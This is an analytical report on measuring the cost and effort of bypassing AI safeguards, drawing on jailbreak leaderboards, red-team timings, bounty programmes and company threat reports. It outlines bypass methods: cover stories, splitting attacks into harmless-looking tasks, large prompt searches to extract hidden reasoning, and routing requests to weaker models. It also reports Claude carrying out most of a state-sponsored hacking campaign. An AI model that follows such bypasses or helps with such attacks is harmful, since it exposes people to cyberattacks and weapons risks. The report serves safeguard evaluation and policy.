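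The order of the models stayed the same under every set of assumptions the researchers tried, but the dollar figures changed. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives a cost of $24 for Grok in the cyber domain, based on the simple average. The attacker in the table pays $206, and one who skips the first trial and runs every attack on 103 requests pays $954. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain by the simple average, but in the table it is the most expensive of the four in which the search succeeded. A regulator could reasonably use these figures to conclude that Grok is easier to jailbreak than Gemini, but not to set a minimum price in dollars.

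All of these costs also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. They cover queries, but not the labour of building the toolkit or the replacement accounts an attacker would need after bans. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI cautions that the figures indicate difficulty and aren't market prices for a jailbreak.

### Why $14,200 is not a price

Where no attack succeeded, Timm and colleagues could not calculate an average, so they used the rule of three described earlier. They conclude with 95% confidence that if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker who searches as they did would have to spend at least $14,200 to find one. The true cost could be $15,000 or $15 million. The same figure appears wherever the search failed, including for Grok and Gemini in biology, so it reflects the size of the search more than the strength of a particular model. If FAR.AI had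 tested twice as many attacks without success, the bound would have roughly doubled, even with the same safeguards.

The announcement describes the spread between models as more than a hundredfold. That is true for Grok, since $14,200 is about 245 times $58, but it compares an estimate with a lower bound. The bound is less than half the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues give their novice, so FAR.AI hasn't shown that Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would withstand even a random search on that budget, although both may well do so. The bound also doesn't apply to other ways of searching, or to someone who needs only one or two answers and might get them from a jailbreak that works on 40% of requests, which would fail FAR.AI's test.

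The biological results for Grok and Gemini are less reassuring than they look because the automated graders missed a third of the biological answers that people had judged to be successful jailbreaks. If the graders missed answers at that rate for every attack, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score about 67% and fall short of the 75% threshold. The miss rate must vary somewhat between attacks, since the older Grok 4.3 did produce ten universal jailbreaks in biology. Still, finding no universal jailbreak is weaker evidence that none exists in biology than in the cyber domain, where the graders missed 11%. According to the announcement, $58 bought an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain. This conflicts with the full report, where neither set of attacks produced a universal jailbreak for that model in biology.

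This problem matters less for the two strongest models. People checked 200 responses from those models' predecessors, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful jailbreaks after a second review.

### A minimum standard built on static attacks

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the results. To meet it, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found version of the listed attacks reliably gets the model to help with weapons or cyberattacks. Other companies already use defences that stop these attacks, so a model that fails has a weakness its developer could have fixed. FAR.AI says that passing doesn't certify a model as secure.

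The standard leaves out adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues call dynamic, because of their cost. Searching against a live model is affordable for a handful of requests but not for hundreds of requests across several models. Timm and colleagues also want the first version to cover cheap attacks that any developer should be able to stop, and they plan to add dynamic ones later.

That is a sensible choice for a minimum, but it limits what the leaderboard can show about the best-protected models. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that static attacks tend to stop making progress against the most robust targets, and that dynamic attacks can be particularly effective against them. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol share first place because neither failed, but an adaptive attacker might find one much easier to break than the other.

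For weaker models, cheap random attacks may be enough to find the worst problems. Across the two vulnerable models and five domains, the success rates of random and expert-guided attacks had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. Where random attacks did well, the expert's attacks usually did better. A regulator with little money could therefore use random attacks to decide which models and domains need attention first.

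But random attacks greatly understated the models' weakness. Only 6.3% of random attacks on Grok were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of expert-guided ones. For Gemini, the share rose from 1.8% to 46%. These increases are about twelvefold and twenty-sixfold, so here too no single multiplier would correct the cheaper test. Grok's share was 3.5 times Gemini's under random attacks, but 1.7 times under expert-guided ones.

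The correlation of 0.93 is also weaker evidence than it seems. It rests on ten pairs of numbers from two models, and both sets of attacks use the same components, so some agreement was likely. Both sets were also static. The expert chose promising combinations from experience but did not change them after seeing a model's replies. The result supports using a cheap static test in place of an expert's static test, but it does not show whether an adaptive attacker would find the same weak points.

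### What $36 bought a hacking agent

An attacker can also spend money on making a model more capable. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave an imaginary adversary eight hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. The adversary used the time to improve a hacking agent based on an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, without help from people or a stronger model. Wei, in *The “Bubble” of Risk*, puts the cost of the eight hours at less than $36.

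The researchers tried five ways of spending the computation. The agent could attempt a task repeatedly, take more steps within one attempt, or rewrite its own instructions after a failure. The adversary could also train the model on its own successful attempts or redesign the procedure that the agent followed. The best result raised the success rate by more than 40% on 36 test tasks from a high-school hacking competition. That increase is relative, so a rise from 50% to 70% would count as 40%. The gains from extra attempts and steps shrank as more were added.

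This experiment measured capability and didn't test whether safeguards could be broken. The adversary had the weights of a model that didn't refuse the tasks, and the $36 made it better at them. Money spent on a jailbreak search would instead buy access to an ability the model already has.

A hacking agent also knows at once whether it has captured the secret text that proves success, and can use that signal to improve. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot for instructions on making a weapon may be unable to tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake. Wei and colleagues also distinguish tasks that an agent can restart from the same position, such as analysing a file on its own machine, from tasks where earlier failures have consequences, such as a login page that locks an account. Repeated attempts help much more with the first kind. A platform that bans suspicious users is more like the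 second.

The experiment bears on the choice of threat model because an evaluator who tests an open-weight model only as its developer released it will underestimate what a user with $36 can do with it. Wei suggests that this could matter in American negligence law, which considers whether a risk was foreseeable, and that a curve of performance against cost would be better evidence of foreseeability than a single score. Evaluators can do the same in safeguard tests by reporting how many answers a red team got at several budgets, instead of only the final number.

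### How a dollar threshold ages

Suppose a regulator accepts a model's safeguards because breaking them took a search costing $10,000. If the price of computation falls fivefold a year, the same search costs $2,000 after one year and $400 after two, even if the developer changes nothing. By then, an attacker with $10,000 can afford a search 25 times as large.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on difficult science and mathematics tests fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025, among the models that offered the best performance for their price. In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI trends, put the fall at thirteenfold a year.

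Other methods show much slower price declines. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, followed list prices across the market instead of only the cheapest model at each level, and found that the capability-adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with an uncertainty range of 10% to 59%. The whole decline came from better models entering the market at similar prices. A given model's price fell by only about 7% a year.

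If each rate continued for two years, a $10,000 search would cost:

| Measure of price | Yearly fall | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress*, slow end | Fivefold | $400 |
| *The Price of Progress*, fast end | Tenfold | $100 |
| Epoch AI | Thirteenfold | $59 |
| Zhu, adjusted for capability | About 40% | About $3,600 |
| Zhu, the same model's own price | About 7% | About $8,700 |

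The declines may not continue. Zhu found no fall in the price per token, adjusted for capability, from January to July 2026. His data can't show whether the price of completing a whole task, which matters more to someone running a search, rose or fell, because he had only one measurement of each model's token use and applied it to earlier months. His data also covered only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch's estimate of a thirteenfold fall in the cost of tasks, so he could not test that estimate. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, observes that the cost per task has risen sharply, and attributes this to models taking on longer tasks. A jailbreak search could also become more expensive if newer models used many more tokens for each attempt.

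The right rate of price decline depends on what the attacker is buying. An attacker who uses a second model to write prompts can switch to whichever is cheapest, so the fast declines apply to that part of the bill. But the attacker must also pay for queries to the protected model, whose price barely changes. Suppose half of the $10,000 search budget goes to each model. If prices fall fivefold a year for the attacker's model and 7% a year for the target, the same search would still cost about $4,500 after two years, mostly for queries to the target.

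A regulator can deal with falling prices by fixing the attacker's budget in dollars and requiring a new test every year at current prices. The same budget then buys a larger search as computation gets cheaper. Old results still go out of date, so a developer should also report how many queries the search used, which models it ran on and what they cost at the time, to let others calculate what the same search would cost now. The developer should list wages and replacement accounts separately, because their costs may not fall with the price of computation.

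## How long expert red teams and bounty hunters take

FAR.AI's prices for a universal jailbreak cover queries to the model but not expert labour. Red teams and bounty programmes measure that labour, usually in hours. Participants also adapt their attacks as they go, whereas FAR.AI's stored attacks did not change.

### Ten minutes or seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute tests companies' safeguards by posing as an attacker. Its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tried, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025. The answers they got were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. For requests about biological misuse, an expert took 10 minutes to break one leading system but more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to break another released six months later. The institute doesn't name either system in this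 comparison or describe the testers' access, such as whether the developers had exempted them from bans.

Two systems are too few to establish the roughly 40-fold improvement reported by UKTN (2025), a British technology news site, and the two times don't measure quite the same thing. The first expert spent 10 minutes finding and applying a vulnerability that was already public, so that figure excludes the time it took to discover the vulnerability. The second expert had to develop a new jailbreak. A static test with up-to-date jailbreaks would probably have exposed the first system, but breaking the second required someone to keep searching.

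The time needed to jailbreak a model can vary widely between developers, even at a single date. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, the head of the institute's red team says that the latest models from some developers take about 30 minutes to jailbreak and those from others about five hours. The institute attributes most of this variation to how much work a company puts into building and testing its defences, and to which systems it chooses to give the best defences.

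The time a bypass takes also depends on the subject of the request, because companies often add monitoring models for one kind of misuse, such as biological weapons, and leave other kinds much less protected. The institute also suggests that a subject with few legitimate uses is easier to defend, because strict filters then block less useful work. Open-weight models, whose users can easily remove the safeguards, took about as little time to bypass as poorly defended commercial models.

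In 2026, the institute's experts tested the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the model's safeguards as the company's strongest to date. The Decoder reports that the testers developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-turn agentic requests, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version. Cyber requests are probably harder to filter than biological ones because security professionals ask many legitimate questions that resemble an attacker's. The slightly shorter time than in the biological test, which took seven hours, therefore doesn't mean that safeguards got worse.

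### Anthropic's bounties

Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers. For the first bounty, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), it invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 183 took an active part over two months. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000 per report. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that of an answer from an unguarded model.

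None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Even across all their reports, no participant got fully detailed answers to more than six. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which gave it an unfair advantage.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that the 183 active participants spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours each. The total exceeds two years of full-time work, but it isn't equivalent to one person searching for that long. If a jailbreak takes 100 hours of accumulated learning, 183 people who each stop after 26 hours may all miss it.

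A public demo in February 2025 shows that the length of a red-team test can change its result. For a week, Anthropic invited anyone to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

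Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) then tested a version of the first-generation design and three successors in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The top prize was $25,000 to $35,000. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to get the model to answer all eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version tested | Recorded effort | Universal jailbreaks found by participants | Time to find one |
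|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | About 4,720 hours | 0 | |
| Public demo, 2025 | About 3,700 hours | 1 | |
| First-generation design, retested | 695,000 queries | 4 | 27 hours on average |
| Single filter that reads request and reply together | 226,000 queries | 1 | 100 hours |
| Two such filters in sequence | 569,000 queries | 0 | |
| Final system, 2026 | 198,000 queries, about 1,736 hours | 0 | |

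Anthropic's public summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, mentions only one universal jailbreak against the first generation. The four in the table come from the later retest.

The final system had one serious failure, a jailbreak that got answers to more than five of the eight questions and took 30 hours to find. This is the best result of the series, but the final system also faced only 198,000 queries, the fewest of the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. Participants found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries against the first-generation design. At that rate, they would find an average of 1.1 in 198,000 queries, so a system no better than the first would have about a one-in-three chance of showing none.

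Counting serious failures, which include jailbreaks that answer only six or seven questions, gives somewhat stronger evidence of improvement. The old design had 13. At that rate, a search of 198,000 queries would find 3.7 on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. Both calculations treat queries as independent, which they aren't. They also ignore that Anthropic gave the later participants sample questions with the grading criteria and raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks, which should have made the later search more productive.

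Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreaks for the system with two filters in sequence, but a footnote in the same paper reports that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A regulator who saw only the bounty result would have thought the system stronger than it was. Cunningham and colleagues don't say whether the same experts attacked the final version.

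Similarly, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, as it announced in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. But someone has since used one to get the model's help with cyberattacks, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, which an author of FAR.AI's research co-wrote.

### A month of attacks on AI agents

A much larger group attacked AI agents in a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK institute in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records. The agents ran on 22 models and worked in 44 simulated settings. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed on every type of misbehaviour tested.

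About 3.4% of attempts in the competition succeeded. The organisers report 12.7% because they divide successes by user sessions, and a session can contain many attempts. Prompt injections worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The prizes totalled $171,800, or less than $3 per success. Anthropic paid $95,000 in its first bounty without getting a universal jailbreak, but the tasks were very different: the competition counted a success when an agent broke one rule once, while Anthropic's participants had to defeat filters built for weapons questions ten times.

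The competition provides better evidence on whether attackers can reuse each other's work. The organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. Most agents failed on nearly every type of misbehaviour within 10 to 100 queries, including agents based on two models that hadn't been in the competition. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models tended to transfer best. Jain and colleagues saw much less transfer, with only 12% of their replayed attacks working on a different model, but they measured single replays, whereas an attacker with 100 proven attacks needs only one to work.

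More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. In the UK institute's comparison, the models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how often the selected attacks succeeded.

### From hours to expected harm

A regulator who learns that a safeguard withstood attacks for seven hours still has to decide whether that is long enough. Clymer and colleagues answer this by treating safeguards as a delay and estimating how many attackers would keep trying long enough to get past them.

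Each red-team member's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time, including the time added for bans. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as an unguarded model gives). The developer then combines the curves and extends them to longer searches than anyone ran, which shows how long a novice would take to reach any given chance of success.

To get from delay to harm, experts estimate how many people try each year, how long they persist and how much damage one success does. The expected yearly harm is

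*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the expected harm from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt lasting *t* days succeeds, and *f*(*t*) describes how long novices keep trying. Developers calculate *R* once for a world with the guarded assistant and once for a world without any assistant. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds. (The formula that Clymer and colleagues print for the second case uses the success curve of an unguarded assistant, apparently by mistake.)

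Suppose ten novices a year attempt an attack that would kill 100 people, and safeguards make each request take four times as long. These numbers are invented.

| Novice gives up after | Share of novices | Chance of success without an assistant | With an unguarded assistant | With a guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 60% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 40 days | 30% | 0% | 10% | 1% |
| 80 days | 10% | 1% | 20% | 4% |

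The delay determines the last column. A novice makes as much progress in 80 days with the guarded assistant as in 20 days with the unguarded one, so the chance of success is 4% for both. The average chance, weighted by the share of novices in each row, is 0.1% without an assistant, 7.4% with an unguarded one and 0.7% with a guarded one. With ten attempts a year and 100 deaths per success, the expected deaths per year are 1, 74 and 7. The assistant therefore adds 73 deaths a year without safeguards and 6 with them.

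If the developer's limit is ten added deaths a year, the guarded assistant passes. But suppose that 30% of novices, rather than 10%, persist for 80 days, and that only 40% give up after 20 days. The guarded assistant then adds 12 deaths and fails, even though the red team's result is the same. Red-teamers can measure the delay, but the developer has to rely on expert judgement to estimate how patient attackers are. A regulator who sets a minimum number of red-team hours is also making that judgement, at least implicitly.

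### Which way the hours mislead

The number of hours to use in such a calculation depends on whose time the evaluator counts. One participant found the only serious jailbreak of Anthropic's final system in 30 hours, but all participants together spent about 1,736 hours. Assuming that every novice needs 30 hours overestimates the risk, because most participants found nothing. Using 1,736 hours underestimates it if many people are searching and the first to succeed tells the others.

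Expert red teams are more skilled than most of the attackers they stand in for. A novice working alone would need more time, so estimates based on expert hours overstate the risk. The UK institute expects a novice to take far longer than seven hours to develop a comparable attack.

Better access has the same effect. Sharma and colleagues described the system's design to participants and usually told them which answers in a first submission had met the threshold. Participants in the public demo could check each answer with an automated grader, while a real attacker might have to carry out the instructions to learn whether the answer was right. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the demo. On a live service, it could investigate suspicious users and patch weaknesses.

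Protecting testers from bans also shortens the hours they need, unless the evaluator adds back the time they would have lost to bans. All these errors make an evaluation more cautious, but Clymer and colleagues warn that very cautious evaluations could burden companies unnecessarily.

Evaluators also overstate the risk when they count partial answers as full successes. Jailbreaks often make a model less competent. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4, its score on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Some of the best-scoring reports in the first bounty succeeded mainly because the grader gave points for long, rambling answers, and Sharma and colleagues think many of these were much less useful than their scores implied.

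Prizes can also make the estimated risk too low. The first bounty paid an average of about $20 per estimated hour, which may not have attracted the best specialists. Participants also had little reason to improve an answer once it had earned its money, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. Anthropic later added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least 75% of an unguarded model's detail. A group that needs the whole answer has a much stronger motive than that bonus provides, so the estimated risk may still be too low. The hours are also uncertain because Sharma and colleagues calibrated them on participants' own reports, and any exaggeration would make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

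Sharing jailbreaks can cause a much larger underestimate, because later attackers skip most of the search, as the institute's expert did with the system that took 10 minutes to break. In the numerical example, a published jailbreak that removed the whole delay would raise the added deaths from six a year towards 73.

The increase wouldn't be immediate, because novices would still need time to carry out their plans. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden release of a universal jailbreak and found that risk took three months to cross their threshold, which would leave time for a developer that responds within one month. This result depends on example parameters and on the assumption that the release doesn't encourage more people to try, although publicity could easily do so. Clymer and colleagues also say their approach is hard to justify for attacks that need only a few requests, and that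 a developer probably couldn't respond in time to harm that unfolds quickly.

A red team that works by hand will also underestimate the risk from an attacker who uses automated tools. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Building such a tool takes hours of expert work, but its users can then pay for computation instead. An evaluator who gives a red team 40 hours should therefore also give it the automated tools a real attacker could obtain, and report the computing costs alongside the hours.

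## What real attackers have been seen to do

Red-teamers and bounty hunters are paid to search for bypasses. Most evidence on whether criminals, spies and weapons builders make a similar effort comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe misuse they detected on their own services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company disrupted and reported between February 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026, in fields from fraud to biology.

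The table sorts five cases by effort. The case about Google's Gemini model comes from iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*, and the other four come from Anthropic's report.

| Effort | Case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | A Chinese app company had Claude play more than 4,700 fake people on dating apps | Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled |
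| Simple deception | Hackers posed as students in hacking contests | They managed to misuse Gemini |
| Persistent retrying | A user linked to Chinese security services asked for a report on suppressing unrest | Claude refused, but after further prompting gave guidance that named ten citizens |
| Organised work | A weapons cell in Yemen hid its purpose and spread work on missile guidance over many sessions | Safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all |
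| A less protected model | A researcher spent weeks planning experiments on avian influenza | The researcher used only Anthropic's weakest models, which have looser safeguards |

Attackers with more resources don't necessarily put more effort into the bypass, as the best-known case shows.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

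The group got past Claude's refusal training with a cover story that its operators worked for legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences. They also built software that divided each attack into technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic doesn't report how many attempts or hours the cover story took. The group probably put far more work into the software, which connected Claude to hacking tools that were mostly free and publicly available.

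The software later saved the operators a lot of labour, because Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Claude also reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

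So a well-funded attacker used a bypass that seems to have taken little effort. The group didn't need a more difficult one, so the case doesn't show that it was unwilling to search for one. The case also shows a weakness in tests that send one openly harmful request at a time, since the group's requests looked legitimate. Monitoring eventually caught the campaign because the activity went on for so long, and Anthropic banned accounts over the next ten days as it identified them. To reproduce this attack, an evaluator would have to give a red team a long project and leave the monitoring on.

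The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) observes that companies generally don't discuss skilled, well-resourced groups like GTG-1002 in the cyber thresholds of their safety frameworks. The Forum also recommends that companies update their threat models as they learn what attackers actually do, which would be a reason to add such groups.

### A search with 12,000 attempts

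The clearest case of a large search comes from companies that wanted to copy Claude. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI labs of covertly distilling Claude on a large scale, which means training their own models on its answers. Distillation is normal when the model's owner agrees to it. The labs particularly wanted the reasoning that Claude writes before its final answer, and Anthropic tries to conceal this reasoning from them.

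One lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for getting Claude to reveal this reasoning. The vast majority failed, and the lab then ran a larger campaign with the techniques that had worked. At five cents a query, the invented price used in the earlier examples, the trial would have cost about $600. FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on each model, about an eighth as many.

The trial itself may have been close to a static attack, if the lab wrote all 12,000 requests in advance. But the lab adapted when it kept the techniques that worked and dropped the rest. Anthropic also reports that, over a longer period, labs developed new techniques as it strengthened its defences.

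ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that Google tracked over 100,000 prompts meant to expose and replicate Gemini's reasoning, and that its systems countered them automatically. That number doesn't show how many different methods the senders tried.

The largest campaign, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. Other attackers avoided the cost of accounts by stealing access from paying customers. One political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. In the earlier cost formula, (*c* + *qA*)/*p*, such an attacker pays almost nothing for each try, *c*, and after a ban needs another stolen key instead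 of a new account. An evaluator who charges a red team full price for tries and accounts may therefore overestimate what the search would cost a thief.

These cases don't transfer directly to weapons risks. The labs were trying to get around a protection against copying, and a leading model's abilities are worth far more to them than a single forbidden answer is to most criminals. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. Still, if its account is accurate, some organisations will try thousands of ways to get past a commercial model's defences and then exploit the ones that work.

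### Switching to a weaker model

An attacker who meets a strong safeguard can also switch to another model. Zhipu, another of the accused labs, wanted to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up after Fable's safeguards made its attacks less effective. Its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they considered those models' safeguards weaker.

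A biology case involved more engineering. In May 2026, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it spread more easily or evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform's developer had already built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse.

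Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The developer then changed the platform to send sensitive biology requests to more permissive models from the start. An automated check before each release was designed to fail if such a request reached Claude. The developer used planning and programming skill to avoid the filter instead of searching for a way through it. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm.

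Anthropic believes such cases show that its strongest safeguards work. It estimates that in the avian influenza case, the weaker models gave limited, mainly clerical help, much less than its best models could have given. Restricting attackers to weaker models is useful, but the benefit would mostly disappear if another company's model were as capable as Anthropic's best and less protected.

Attackers who use several models aren't always trying to avoid safeguards. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that people misusing AI increasingly seemed to combine models. In one of its examples, an influence operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts for video generators. The operation seems to have combined models simply because it needed a different tool to make the videos.

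### Do real attackers search?

Many academic attacks guide their search with gradients, which show what small changes to an input would most alter a model's output. Apruzzese and colleagues, who wrote *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, worked with people from industry and could not identify anyone who had used gradients in a real attack, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites their finding that there is no concrete evidence of such an attack on systems that detect network break-ins.

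Some apparent counterexamples are the work of researchers. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real attacks on machine learning, most of them from a public catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. In some of these cases, academics had attacked a real product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it.

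This is good evidence against one computationally demanding kind of attack, but much weaker evidence against searching in general. The tester in the earlier example, who rewrote her prompt until the fortieth try, also searched without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that real attackers may not use gradients, and suggests they could try random changes and keep the best ones. The reasons that gradients are impractical against intrusion detectors also don't all apply to chatbots. Outsiders can't normally query a company's intrusion detector, but anyone can send messages to a public chatbot and read the replies.

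*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) draws eight lessons from Microsoft's tests of more than 100 products. It describes red-teaming as trying to imitate real attacks on whole systems, which goes beyond safety benchmarks for the model alone. This evidence shows what testers can do to a product, but it can't establish which methods criminals prefer.

The 2026 data partly support the theory that most attackers avoid work they don't need to do. Anthropic found that none of the hacking operations in its report depended on an entirely new technique. The hackers relied on stolen passwords, unpatched devices, phishing and other familiar methods, and saved labour by having AI carry them out.

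But two of the same operations did search persistently for ways past other defences. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware. If a product did, the agents rebuilt the malware and tested it again until it went undetected. This was an adaptive attack on antivirus software, and each round took almost no human labour. Another group, whose members included two Chinese undergraduates, used AI around the clock to look for weaknesses in network equipment. One of its workflows found more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month.

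Neither search was aimed at a chatbot's safeguards, but both show that AI has made searching easy enough for some attackers to do it routinely. A record from before 2025 may therefore underestimate how much searching to expect. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) similarly describes attackers moving from early experiments with AI to "industrial-scale" use.

### What the record leaves out

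Observed effort can be misleading even if a company detects every attacker. Let *W* be the number of attempts an attacker is willing to make and *N* the number needed to succeed. The company sees only

min(*W*, *N*),

whichever is smaller. If a safeguard fails on the first try, *N* is 1, and a curious teenager and a spy agency each make one attempt. The company learns nothing about which of them would have made 10,000. Statisticians call this censoring. It makes low effort against weak safeguards nearly useless as evidence that attackers won't search.

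Cases where a safeguard held at first are more informative, and the attackers reacted in different ways. The lab that wanted Claude's reasoning ran its large trial. Zhipu switched models, and the user linked to Chinese security services asked again. When Claude refused to name real people as militants, a Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic settled for attributing the claims to anonymous sources. Only the lab and the user who asked again tried to get past the same safeguard.

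Nobody can work out from these reports what share of attackers react in each way. Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. That selection makes unusual effort look more common than it is. Censoring has the opposite effect, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

The known cases are also biased toward attackers who are easier to detect. GTG-1002 was active long enough to attract attention, but someone who asks three careful questions from a clean account might go unnoticed. The biology platform used a service that doesn't retain customers' data, which made its requests harder to inspect. Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines may never appear in a company's records. Companies can sometimes confirm a case with outside evidence. For example, Microsoft separately described the Russian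 group's hotel Wi-Fi attacks. But outside investigators usually see the damage and not the conversations, so they can't check how the attacker got past the model's safeguards.

The same problem affects the apparently good record of the strongest models. Anthropic's report includes only one case of misuse of Fable or its Mythos models, which involved distillation. Strong safeguards may have deterred attackers, or successful attacks may have gone unnoticed. Fable is also recent, so attackers have had less time to work on it.

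More capable models may also attract attackers who had no use for the earlier ones. A Russian-speaking criminal group that had previously broken into hotel booking systems attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. It wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed. The group was trying to reach the model, not jailbreak it, so the case doesn't measure willingness to search for jailbreaks. But it does suggest that criminals may change targets to get a better model.

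### Crime, weapons and biology

For hacking, the record is good enough to answer the question. State-backed groups and criminals can run long automated searches, and some have done so against security software. They will also deceive a model, replace banned accounts and steal other people's access. The threat reports give less direct evidence that they run large searches for jailbreaks, perhaps because easier methods have worked. A regulator would be taking a considerable risk by assuming that nobody would start searching once those methods stopped working.

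Conventional weapons are an intermediate case. The Yemeni cell continued despite many refusals and used several copies of Claude as a small engineering team. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what went wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon. But the case shows that a group with a lethal purpose will keep working around safeguards when a model is useful enough.

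There is much less evidence about biological attacks. Anthropic describes five cases, all involving working scientists, and believes that no private company had published such evidence before. It also examined 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had harmful uses. The five cases show that people with relevant training evade access controls and route requests around biological filters, but none includes a known plan for a mass-casualty attack.

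The absence of such a plan is weak evidence because these plots would be rare even if the danger were real. Suppose that once every ten years, some group seriously attempts such an attack with a company's model, and that the company would detect half of these attempts (both numbers are invented). The expected number of detected cases in two years is 0.1, and the chance of seeing none is e<sup>−0.1</sup>, or about 90%. If no such groups existed, the chance would be 100%. Two years without a detected case therefore hardly distinguish between the two possibilities, and a decision about biological safeguards has to depend mainly on how much harm a single success could do.

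## How older security rules specify an attacker

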